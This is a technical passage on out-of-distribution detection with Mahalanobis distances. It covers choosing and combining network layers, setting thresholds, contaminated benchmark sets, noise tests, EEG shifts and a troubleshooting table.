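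### A rule for picking one layer without OOD data

Jimenez and Katzfuss look for a layer that separates the classes well but hasn't yet erased the differences between inputs of the same class. They measure those differences by the within-class share of the variance,

$$\text{share}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_0)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the shared covariance and $\Sigma_0$ the total covariance, as before. A share near zero means that each class has collapsed almost to a point. The procedure has five steps:

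1. Run the training inputs through the network and compute the share at every layer.
2. At every layer, assign each validation input to the class with the nearest mean in ordinary distance, and record the accuracy.
3. Discard the layers whose share is below 0.2.
4. Choose the remaining layer with the highest accuracy. If the share is very close to 0.2 there, use the layers just before and just after the cutoff together.
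5. Project the chosen output to fewer dimensions, keeping the smallest number that leaves the share and the accuracy nearly unchanged, and fit the Gaussians.

In the earlier example, the two classes have means $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$ and variance 1 in each feature. The within-class variances add up to 2 and the total variances to 11, so the share is 0.18, which is below the cutoff of 0.2, and the layer fails. If the second feature is multiplied by 3, the sums become 10 and 19, the share rises to 0.53, and the layer passes, although the classification accuracy and all Mahalanobis distances stay the same. A layer can therefore pass or fail because of the scale of its features. The cutoff is also a convention, not a derived value.

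The rule finds usable layers even in networks trained without spectral normalization, which DDU relies on to prevent feature collapse. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with spectral normalization, the share stayed above 0.2 until the final layer. Without it, the share fell below 0.2 earlier, but several inner layers were still above 0.2 and classified about as accurately as the network itself. The rule chose a layer with a share of 0.28 and an accuracy of 95%.

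Jimenez and Katzfuss then trained networks on handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous, and used images of clothing as OOD inputs. They fitted a separate Gaussian to each class, as DDU does. With a ResNet-18, the last hidden layer, spectral normalization and the chosen inner layer all gave an AUROC of 99%, so the test was too easy to separate them. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, moving to the inner layer raised AUROC from 93% to nearly 100%. This is encouraging because DDU had performed close to chance with VGG-16 on ImageNet-O, but clothing is much easier to tell from digits than ImageNet-O's images are from ImageNet's.

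They also replaced the network's predictions with those of a linear classifier on the inner layer. For VGG-16, this lowered the AUROC for recognizing ambiguous digits by the entropy of the predictions from 98% to 95%. Using the inner layer only for the density and keeping the original predictions avoids this loss.

Any rule that uses only ID data will select the same layer whether the shift is sensor noise or a new species of animal. It can help a builder avoid a collapsed last layer, but it can't identify the best layer for an unknown shift.

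### Layer weights learned from OOD examples

Lee and colleagues avoided choosing a layer by computing a score at the end of every block and adding the scores with weights:

$$S(x)=\sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell\,s_\ell(x).$$

Here $s_\ell(x)$ is the distance to the nearest class mean at layer $\ell$. A logistic regression trained to separate 1,000 ID images from 1,000 OOD images sets the weights $\alpha_\ell$, which should be near zero for layers that don't help. For the CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, combining layers raised AUROC from 93.9% to 98.4% and cut FPR95 from 45.5% to 8.6%, without perturbing the inputs.

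Lee and colleagues tuned the detector on adversarial images, which are ID images with small changes designed to make the classifier fail. This is more realistic than tuning on the OOD dataset used for testing. The table gives AUROC in percent for their ResNet, with both the layer weights and the input perturbation tuned. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Training data | OOD inputs | Tuned on the test's OOD dataset | Tuned on adversarial images |
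|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 99.1 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 98.2 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 98.2 | 82.3 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the detector keeps its performance without OOD examples. That holds for the CIFAR-10 network on scenes, but not for the CIFAR-100 network, where FPR95 on house numbers rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. The result also depends on the architecture, since a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 lost only 0.1 points on LSUN.

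In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) fitted weights for the four stages of a ResNet on one OOD dataset at a time, then tested each set on all the OOD datasets for that task. Early stages received the most weight for some changes in microscope slides of tissue, middle stages for some changes in endoscopic video, and late stages for ImageNet. The weights differed even between NINCO and SSB-Hard, another set of near OOD photographs for ImageNet.

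In their wider comparison, the learned combination averaged an AUROC of 98.4% on three medical tasks, compared with 83.5% for the last hidden layer alone. On ImageNet it averaged 54.4%, barely better than guessing, while the last hidden layer reached 89.8%. Learned weights are therefore useful when the builder has real examples of the relevant shift, such as scans from the scanner a hospital is about to install. Without such examples, they can perform far worse than the last hidden layer alone.

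Anthony and Kamnitsas found the same sensitivity with their artificial marks on X-rays, where the best weights for a grey square made a white ring harder to detect. Park, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied gradual changes, such as the age of the people in photographs, in *Natural Attribute-Based Shift Detection*. They did not tune weights on OOD data because this biases the detector towards the tuning set. Instead, they used either the last hidden layer or an equal-weight sum.

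### Adding scores without learned weights

An equal-weight sum gives wider layers more influence because their distances vary more. For Gaussian features, the squared Mahalanobis distance in a layer with $d$ features has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. The four stages of a ResNet-18 have 64, 128, 256 and 512 features, so their standard deviations are about 11, 16, 23 and 32. If the layers vary independently, the widest one accounts for 53% of the variance of the sum.

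Suppose a shift raises the distance in just one layer by four of that layer's standard deviations. The table gives the approximate AUROC for four ways of adding the scores.

| Score added for each layer | Shift in the 64-feature layer | Shift in the 512-feature layer |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 77% | 98% |
| Squared distance divided by the number of features | 98% | 77% |
| Square root of the distance | 89% | 91% |
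| Standardized distance | 92% | 92% |

Dividing each layer's squared distance by its number of features makes the narrowest layer dominate the combined score. Taking the square root of the squared distance works better because, for Gaussian features, the result has a standard deviation of about 0.71 at any width.

Real features can be much less even than this. If a few unreliable directions give the 512-feature layer's distance a standard deviation of 300 instead of 32, the plain sum detects the shift in the narrow layer with an AUROC of 54%. Taking square roots raises this to about 60%, while standardizing still gives 92%. The X-ray networks may have had such a layer. When Anthony and Kamnitsas added unstandardized distances with equal weights, leaving out the last hidden layer of the ResNet-18 raised its AUROC for detecting pacemakers from 64.5% to 71.4%.

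Ziomek and colleagues fit a single Gaussian per block, without classes, and take a plain average of the squared distances over blocks. They report that in deeper networks this gives a better signal than the last layer alone. All twelve blocks in their vision transformer have the same width, so width can't distort the average there, but the last stage of their ResNet-152 has eight times as many features as the first.

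Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2021), in *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use Rippel and colleagues' detector with one Gaussian per layer and add the square roots. The detector had the highest average AUROC of the methods compared over 73 experiments, grouped into five tasks, with photographs, manufactured parts and medical images. With a ResNet-101 it reached 86.5%, against 84.1% for the best competitor, which fine-tunes its network on the ID images. The benchmark compares complete methods, so it doesn't show how much the detector gains from using several layers.

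Standardizing requires only ID data. The combined score is

$$S(x)=\sum_{\ell}\frac{s_\ell(x)-m_\ell}{\sigma_\ell},$$

where $m_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of the score at layer $\ell$. Anthony and Kamnitsas compute them on the training set, but held-out inputs are safer. In the earlier example with 512 features and 1,000 samples, the distances have a standard deviation of about 22 on the fitting data and 94 on new inputs. Dividing by 22 would leave that layer with more than four times the intended spread, and it would dominate the sum again.

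Standardizing the scores doesn't correct for duplication among them. If eight of ten summed scores come from late blocks that respond almost identically, the sum is mostly a late-layer score. Using one output per stage, or evenly spaced transformer blocks, reduces this problem.

### Separate detectors and their false alarms

Any sum of layer scores can dilute a shift that appears at only one depth. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore divided their networks into four branches at the points where the resolution drops. They added the standardized scores within each branch and kept the four totals as separate detectors. The table gives each branch's AUROC in percent for pacemakers, using only ReLU outputs.

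| Network | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 | Branch 4 | Best single module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 71.7 | 76.2 | 75.1 |
| VGG-16 | 61.2 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 76.2 | 76.4 |

The best branch was about as good as the best single module, and picking one of four branches is easier than picking one of several dozen modules. For patients of the unseen sex, the third branch was best in ResNet-18 and the fourth in VGG-16.

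Anthony and Kamnitsas flagged a scan if any of the four detectors did, which let them use the branches without knowing the shift. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of ID scans accepted and the share of OOD scans flagged. Across both tasks, the four detectors together reached 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a sum with optimized weights and 67.6% for an equal-weight sum. But they chose the four thresholds by a grid search on the same pacemaker and unseen-sex tasks, and they describe the result as an upper bound. A detector with four thresholds can also fit those tasks more closely than a detector with one.

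Without OOD data, the thresholds have to come from the false-alarm rate. If four detectors are independent and each flags 5% of ID inputs, the share that at least one of them flags is

$$1-(1-0.05)^4=18.5\%.$$

To keep the overall rate at 5%, each detector must run at

$$1-(1-0.05)^{1/4}=1.3\%.$$

The stricter thresholds catch fewer OOD inputs. The next table shows the share each design catches at an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, assuming four independent scores with normal distributions.

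| Effect of the shift | One layer, affected by the shift | Any of four detectors | Standardized sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations in one layer | 64% | 43% | 26% |
| One standard deviation in all four layers | 26% | 37% | 64% |

Separate detectors for each layer work better than a sum of the layer scores when a shift appears at one depth, but the sum is better if the shift appears weakly at every depth. In the first row, a single layer does best only if the builder picked the right one. Any of the other three would catch 5% of the OOD inputs, no more than its false-alarm rate.

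Scores from different layers of one network are unlikely to be independent, because an atypical in-distribution image may look unusual at several layers, so their false alarms overlap. With four normally distributed scores, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, about 11% at 0.8, and 5% if the scores are identical. Running each detector at 1.3% keeps the total at or below 5% in all these cases, but this is stricter than necessary and misses OOD inputs that a looser threshold would catch.

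A builder can measure the overlap between detectors instead of assuming it. For each held-out ID input, the builder finds the share of held-out inputs that score higher on each of the four detectors, and keeps the smallest share. Setting a common cutoff at the 5th percentile of these smallest shares accounts for any correlation between the detectors. The held-out set should be large, because at a rate of 1.3% per detector, only about 13 of 1,000 inputs fall beyond each threshold.

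### Fusing the layers before fitting

All the methods above fit each layer separately, so they can't detect an unusual combination of values across layers if each layer's values are normal on their own. If the two correlated features in the first worked example came from different layers, adding separate scores would give $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ the same total. Only a joint covariance would flag $(1,-1)$, which goes against the correlation.

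Krumpl and colleagues' method, PRISM, fits one model to all the layers together. It averages each layer's output over positions or tokens, rescales the result to unit length, and concatenates the vectors, which gives 3,840 features for a ResNet-50 with four stages. PCA then keeps the 512 directions of highest variance. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean within those directions, using a shared covariance, multiplied by the squared length of the part of the vector outside them. PRISM requires no layer weights or OOD data, and adds less than 1% to the running time for batches of 16 or more images.

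Multiplying the two factors keeps their scales from affecting the ranking. But the factors can cancel, so an input with twice the usual distance and half the usual remainder looks ordinary. Standardizing the factors and adding them worked almost as well, with an average AUROC of 93.2% compared with 93.5% for the product.

Krumpl and colleagues compared PRISM with 22 other methods, using the same settings throughout. The table shows average AUROC in percent for the relevant methods. The natural-image tasks are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the industrial tasks involve sorting almonds, wheat and other foods.

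| Method | Natural images | Medical | Industrial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 80.8 | 83.5 | 95.3 | 86.5 |
| Last hidden layer, unit length | 87.2 | 84.1 | 96.1 | 89.1 |
| Several layers, weights learned from OOD data | 74.8 | 98.4 | 93.8 | 89.0 |
| PRISM | 90.4 | 94.9 | 96.6 | 93.9 |

Further tests separate the sources of the gain. These averages cover ImageNet and the medical and industrial tasks, but not CIFAR.

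| Version | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer, unit length | 88.4 | 39.4 |
| Same score at each layer, equal weights | 90.1 | 32.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the joined vector | 92.8 | 24.8 |
| Full PRISM | 93.5 | 23.7 |
| PRISM without unit-length rescaling of each layer | 87.9 | 36.8 |

Fitting the joined vector improved AUROC more than moving from one layer to an equal-weight combination, or from the joined distance to the full score. Without rescaling (last row), the layers with the largest values dominate the PCA, and AUROC falls slightly below that of the last hidden layer alone. The number of PCA directions matters much less than rescaling, since AUROC stayed between 93.0% and 93.5% with anywhere from 128 to 768 directions.

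PRISM is weaker on near OOD inputs. For the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, its AUROC was 68.8% on SSB-Hard and 83.4% on NINCO, compared with 75.4% and 86.4% for the unit-length distance at the last hidden layer. PRISM did better on close-up photographs of textures, with 97.8% compared with 94.7%. These results fit the layer-by-layer pattern described earlier for textures and new objects.

A builder who expects both kinds of input can run the fused score and the last-layer score as two separate detectors. If each flags 2.5% of held-out ID inputs, together they flag at most 5%, however correlated the scores are.

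## Testing a fitted score before relying on it

For any choice of layer, scaling and covariance, a builder can measure how often the detector rejects ordinary inputs with ID data alone. Measuring how often it detects OOD inputs also requires OOD data, and a careless choice of that data can make the detector look better or worse than it is.

### Splitting the ID data and setting the threshold

The ID data need to be split into three parts. The builder fits the means and covariance on the first part, which is usually the network's training set. The second part is for setting the threshold, because distances on the fitting data are too small. The third part is for testing, and is used only to measure the resulting rejection rate.

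To aim for a 5% rejection rate, the detector flags any new input that scores above the $k$-th largest of the $n$ scores in the threshold part, where $k$ is $0.05(n+1)$ rounded down. If new ID inputs come from the same source as the threshold inputs, each is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so the detector flags it with probability $k/(n+1)$. This works for any score, Gaussian or not. With 200 threshold inputs, $k$ is 10 and the probability is 4.98%.

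That probability is an average over all the threshold sets the builder might have drawn. The true rate for any one set varies around it with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.05\times0.95/n}$.

| Threshold inputs | Standard deviation | 95% range of the true rate | False alarms in 10,000 ID inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 points | 2.4% to 8.4% | 240 to 840 |
| 5,000 | 0.3 points | 4.4% to 5.6% | 440 to 560 |

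The test part adds its own sampling error. With 200 inputs in each part, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so a result of 8% is no evidence of a fault, though it would be strong evidence with 5,000 inputs in each part.

These figures assume independent inputs. Suppose 5,000 threshold recordings come from 50 patients, 100 each, and rejections within a patient have a correlation of 0.1. The sampling error is then as large as with about 460 independent recordings. All of a patient's recordings also have to go into the same part of the data split, as they do in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*. In that study, the threshold for a different detector was set on validation data to reject 1% of ID segments, and it rejected 1.5% of segments from new people.

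### Rejection rates by class

An overall rate of 5% can hide a rate of 1% in one class and 15% in another. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, so each class's rate has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, and a class with a rate below 3% or above 7% is worth investigating. Rates are also worth checking separately for each hospital, camera or patient group.

ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, too few to judge a single class, but the pattern across classes is still informative. If every class had a true rejection rate of 5%, about 923 of the 1,000 classes would have at least one rejected image, and about three would have eight or more. For one ImageNet model, Müller and Hein found rejected images in 634 classes with raw features and 728 after unit-length normalization. The rejections were more evenly spread after normalization, but still far from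 even. Some of the remaining unevenness may be legitimate, since some classes contain more odd photographs than others.

### OOD tests that played no part in the design

Covariate shift and semantic novelty need separate test sets, each with near and far cases. For an ImageNet classifier, Wang and colleagues test covariate shift with ImageNet-R, which contains artworks, and ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as noise and blur at several strengths. For semantic novelty, they use the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), which draws its classes from the larger ImageNet-21k. Whether a dataset is near or far depends on the training data. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) measures this distance with CLIP features and places images of house numbers at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 but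 far from TinyImageNet.

Long and colleagues argue that no sharp line separates ID from OOD. Some benchmarks count an "African bush elephant" as OOD for a classifier whose classes include "African elephant". When they graded images by semantic shift, the AUROC of most detectors was nearly 40 points higher at the greatest shift than at the smallest. A single average therefore depends heavily on which images are in the test set, and results at several degrees of shift are more informative.

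The builder should fix the layer, scaling, covariance, regularization and threshold before running the final test. Trying many settings on the test set and keeping the best inflates the result. If 20 equally good settings have independent measurement errors of one AUROC point, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.9 points better than it is. If a choice requires OOD examples, they should come from a separate development set that differs in kind from the final test sets.

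Wang and colleagues found a related problem with Outlier Exposure, a method that trains the network on examples of OOD data. It performed nearly perfectly on several small benchmarks but poorly at ImageNet scale. They attribute much of its earlier success to overlap between the OOD images used for training and testing.

### ID images inside OOD test sets

Many OOD test sets for ImageNet contain ImageNet objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) checked 400 random images from each commonly used test set for such objects and did not count unclear cases.

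| Test set | Images that show an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images come from a category that ImageNet has under another name, such as "hayfield" in Places, which corresponds to "hay" in ImageNet. Others happen to show an ImageNet object, like a plane in a picture labelled "sky".

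Write $p$ for the share of ID images in the test set, $a$ for the share of those that the detector accepts, and $f$ for the share of true OOD images that it accepts. The measured error is

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{measured}} = p\,a+(1-p)\,f.$$

On Places, a detector that rejects every OOD image and accepts 95% of ID images would have a measured error of 57%. Contamination can also reverse a ranking. Suppose detector A accepts 95% of the ID images and 20% of the OOD images in Places. Detector B often fails to notice familiar objects in the background, so it accepts only 60% of the ID images, and it accepts 40% of the OOD images. A's measured error is 65% and B's is 52%, although B wrongly accepts twice as many OOD images.

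AUROC has a similar ceiling. If the ID images in SSB-Hard score like ordinary ID images, a perfect detector reaches only about 79% on that dataset. Krumpl and colleagues measured 75.4% for the unit-length distance, which would be close to the maximum.

Removing the contaminated images lowered the Mahalanobis distance's FPR95 on a vision transformer by 33 points on Species and 26 points on Places. It lowered the FPR95 of the highest class probability by less, 26 and 20 points respectively, so contamination had hidden part of the distance's advantage.

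NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") corrects this problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked all 5,879 of its images by eye and removed any with a visible or possible ImageNet object. They also released 2,715 cleaned images from eleven older test sets. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-curated alternative, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

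Even a clean test set covers only some kinds of OOD input. More than half of NINCO's 64 classes come from a collection of plant, animal and fungus photographs. All 64 are OOD only with respect to ImageNet's thousand classes, so the builder of any other classifier has to inspect a random sample of the test images by hand. The sample should not be limited to images that the detector accepted, because correcting only those would overstate the detector's performance.

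Results for each OOD class are also more useful than their average. The vision transformer with the lowest average error on NINCO accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which they confuse with bagels. A similar network trained on ImageNet-21k, which has a fur seal class, classified 92% of the seals correctly, so it is possible to recognize them.

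### Black frames and synthetic noise

Bitterwolf and colleagues also built 17 simple tests from artificial images, such as all-black frames, plain colours and several kinds of noise. A covered lens or a broken camera can produce images like these. Each test has 400 images, and a detector fails if it accepts more than 10% of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failures separately, since an average over many datasets could hide the fact that a detector accepts every black frame.

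Detectors that did well on photographs often failed these tests. The plain and relative Mahalanobis distances each failed several of them on at least 21 of 26 models. On a ConvNeXt network, the plain distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while the highest class probability rejected them all.

Müller and Hein trace these failures to the short feature vectors that plain images tend to produce, and they repeated the tests with the vectors normalized to unit length.

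| Model | Tests failed, raw features | Tests failed, unit length |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 10 | 0 |
| CLIP vision transformer, base size | 14 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 4 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet only | 16 | 15 |
| DeiT3-B, ImageNet only | 14 | 15 |
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows show the most favourable kind of result. Of the 39 models in their full results, 20 still failed at least one test after normalization, and three failed one more test than before. Normalization therefore doesn't replace the tests, which take only a few minutes to run.

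### Brain recordings that looked too familiar

In the EEG study, experimenters altered real recordings in controlled ways, so they knew which inputs had changed and how. They trained one network on the TUAB dataset to tell normal from abnormal recordings, and another on the CAUEEG dataset to recognize dementia and mild cognitive impairment. They then fitted class means and a shared covariance to the last hidden layer. The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance in percent.

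| Change to the recording | TUAB | CAUEEG |
|---|---|---|
| Reference electrode moved to the top of the head | 85.1 | 92.5 |
| All channels shuffled | 77.5 | 79.9 |
| Resampled from 100 to 200 Hz | 65.4 | 64.0 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz removed | 54.1 | 51.9 |
| Frequencies below 2 Hz removed | 34.8 | 26.3 |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz removed | 28.5 | 15.3 |

High-pass filtering, which removes low frequencies, made the recordings look more familiar than the originals, and stronger filtering increased the effect. A detector based on a generative model, Signal in the Noise, could still detect the altered recordings, reaching 87.2% and 89.9% on the strongest filter. A builder who tested only new references and shuffled channels would have concluded that the distance works well on changed recordings.

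The study also measured how rejecting inputs affects diagnostic accuracy. The network's accuracy was 80.5% on the original TUAB recordings and 67.5% on an equal mix of those recordings and versions resampled to 200 Hz. On the mix, rejecting inputs with Signal in the Noise raised accuracy to 80.7%, while rejecting the least confident predictions raised it only to 69.3%. On the original recordings alone, rejecting by confidence worked better, giving 83.8% compared with 80.8% for Signal in the Noise. An OOD score does little to catch mistakes on ordinary inputs, so a deployed system usually needs an uncertainty measure as well.

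### How AUROC falls below 50%

As with the house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 network, AUROC falls below 50% when OOD features vary less than ID features and stay near a class mean. It can do so even if their average has clearly moved. For a single Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, OOD features with mean $m$ and covariance $S$ have an average distance of

$$\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}S)+(m-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(m-\mu).$$

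With 64 features, suppose a filter reduces the standard deviation in every direction to 70% of its ID value and moves the mean by four ID standard deviations. The remaining spread contributes $64\times0.49=31.4$ to the average distance and the shift in the mean contributes 16, for a total of 47.4, compared with 64 for ID inputs. The AUROC is about 11%, despite the large shift in the mean.

High-pass filtering may work this way, because slow waves account for much of an EEG signal's strength and removing them weakens it. The study did not test this for the Mahalanobis distance, but it found a similar effect with the likelihood from a generative model, which was highest for completely flat recordings. However, the two scores responded differently to removing frequencies above 15 Hz. The likelihood's AUROC fell below 2%, while that of the Mahalanobis distance stayed near 50%.

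A builder can flag distances that are unusually small as well as unusually large, instead of reversing the score. The EEG study tested this with the generative likelihood on TUAB. Scoring each input by how far its likelihood lay from the ID average raised AUROC from 1.6% to 97.5% for the 15 Hz low-pass filter, but only from 36.7% to 54.6% for the 8 Hz high-pass filter. For fully shuffled channels, which the likelihood already detected, AUROC fell from 82.3% to 72.6%. A two-sided threshold is therefore best used only for shifts that make the distance much too small.

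### Where Mahalanobis scores rank

Even a score that passes all these tests may not be the best one for the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on small convolutional networks trained in three ways and on fine-tuned vision transformers, using four small-image training sets. They tuned settings on ID data only. Their measure is the share of inputs that the detector accepts although they are OOD or misclassified, averaged over all thresholds. For each training set and distance of shift, they identified the group of scores statistically indistinguishable from the best.

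Unit-length normalization improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13, a convolutional network, and in 61% on the vision transformers, but the normalized distance was rarely in the top group. On VGG-13, scores based on the classifier's raw outputs did best for near inputs, and scores that compare features with class prototypes or decision boundaries did best for farther ones. On the vision transformers, scores that measure how poorly a few principal directions reconstruct the feature vector often did best.

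At ImageNet scale, by contrast, the normalized distance was the best of 21 scores in 34% of the 376 combinations of 47 models and eight OOD datasets, more often than any other score. The plain distance was best in 6%. The normalized distance was also the best single choice for the ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT-B/16 models, but not for ResNet-50s. These results call for some caution because three of the eight datasets (Places, SSB-Hard and ImageNet-O) contain many ID images.

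Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which detectors would work well from the geometry of a network's features. The prediction worked between two convolutional networks, but on ImageNet the best of about eight predicted scores was only slightly better than the best of the same number chosen at random. No measurement of the features yet replaces comparing the scores directly. For a large ImageNet model, the normalized distance is a good first candidate. For a small network, a builder should test it against at least one score based on the classifier's outputs and one based on reconstruction.

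### Symptoms, causes and checks

The table lists common faults and a quick way to confirm each one.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The detector rejects far more new ID inputs than intended | Threshold set on the fitting data, or too few samples for the covariance | Compare average distances on fitting and held-out data |
| A few classes account for most rejections | Classes differ in spread or in feature length | Compute the average held-out distance for each class, before and after unit-length normalization |
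| Most accepted OOD inputs fall into one class | A very broad class, with separate covariances and no determinant term | Add the determinant, or switch to a shared covariance |
| The ranking changes when the constant added to the diagonal changes | Near-zero eigenvalues | Measure held-out variance along the last eigenvectors |
| Some distances are negative | Rounding error in the covariance | Refit in double precision and inspect the smallest eigenvalue |
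| Black or plain images pass | Short feature vectors count as familiar | Plot score against feature length, then refit at unit length |
| Detection gets worse after unit-length normalization | Feature length carried useful information | Test length alone as a score |
| AUROC is below 50% on every OOD set | Reversed sign | Score a feature vector very far from all class means |
| AUROC is below 50% on one kind of shift | OOD features vary less than ID features | Compare the average distances and spreads of the two groups |
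| The detector catches far inputs but misses new classes that resemble known ones | Directions common to all classes swamp the useful ones | Compute the relative distance on the same features |
| The detector catches new classes but misses noise or blur | The layer has discarded fine detail | Fit the same score to an earlier stage |
| Adding layers does not help | One layer dominates the sum | Compare the standard deviations of the layers' scores on held-out inputs |
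| The error is high on one public OOD set only | ID images in that set | Inspect a few hundred random images |
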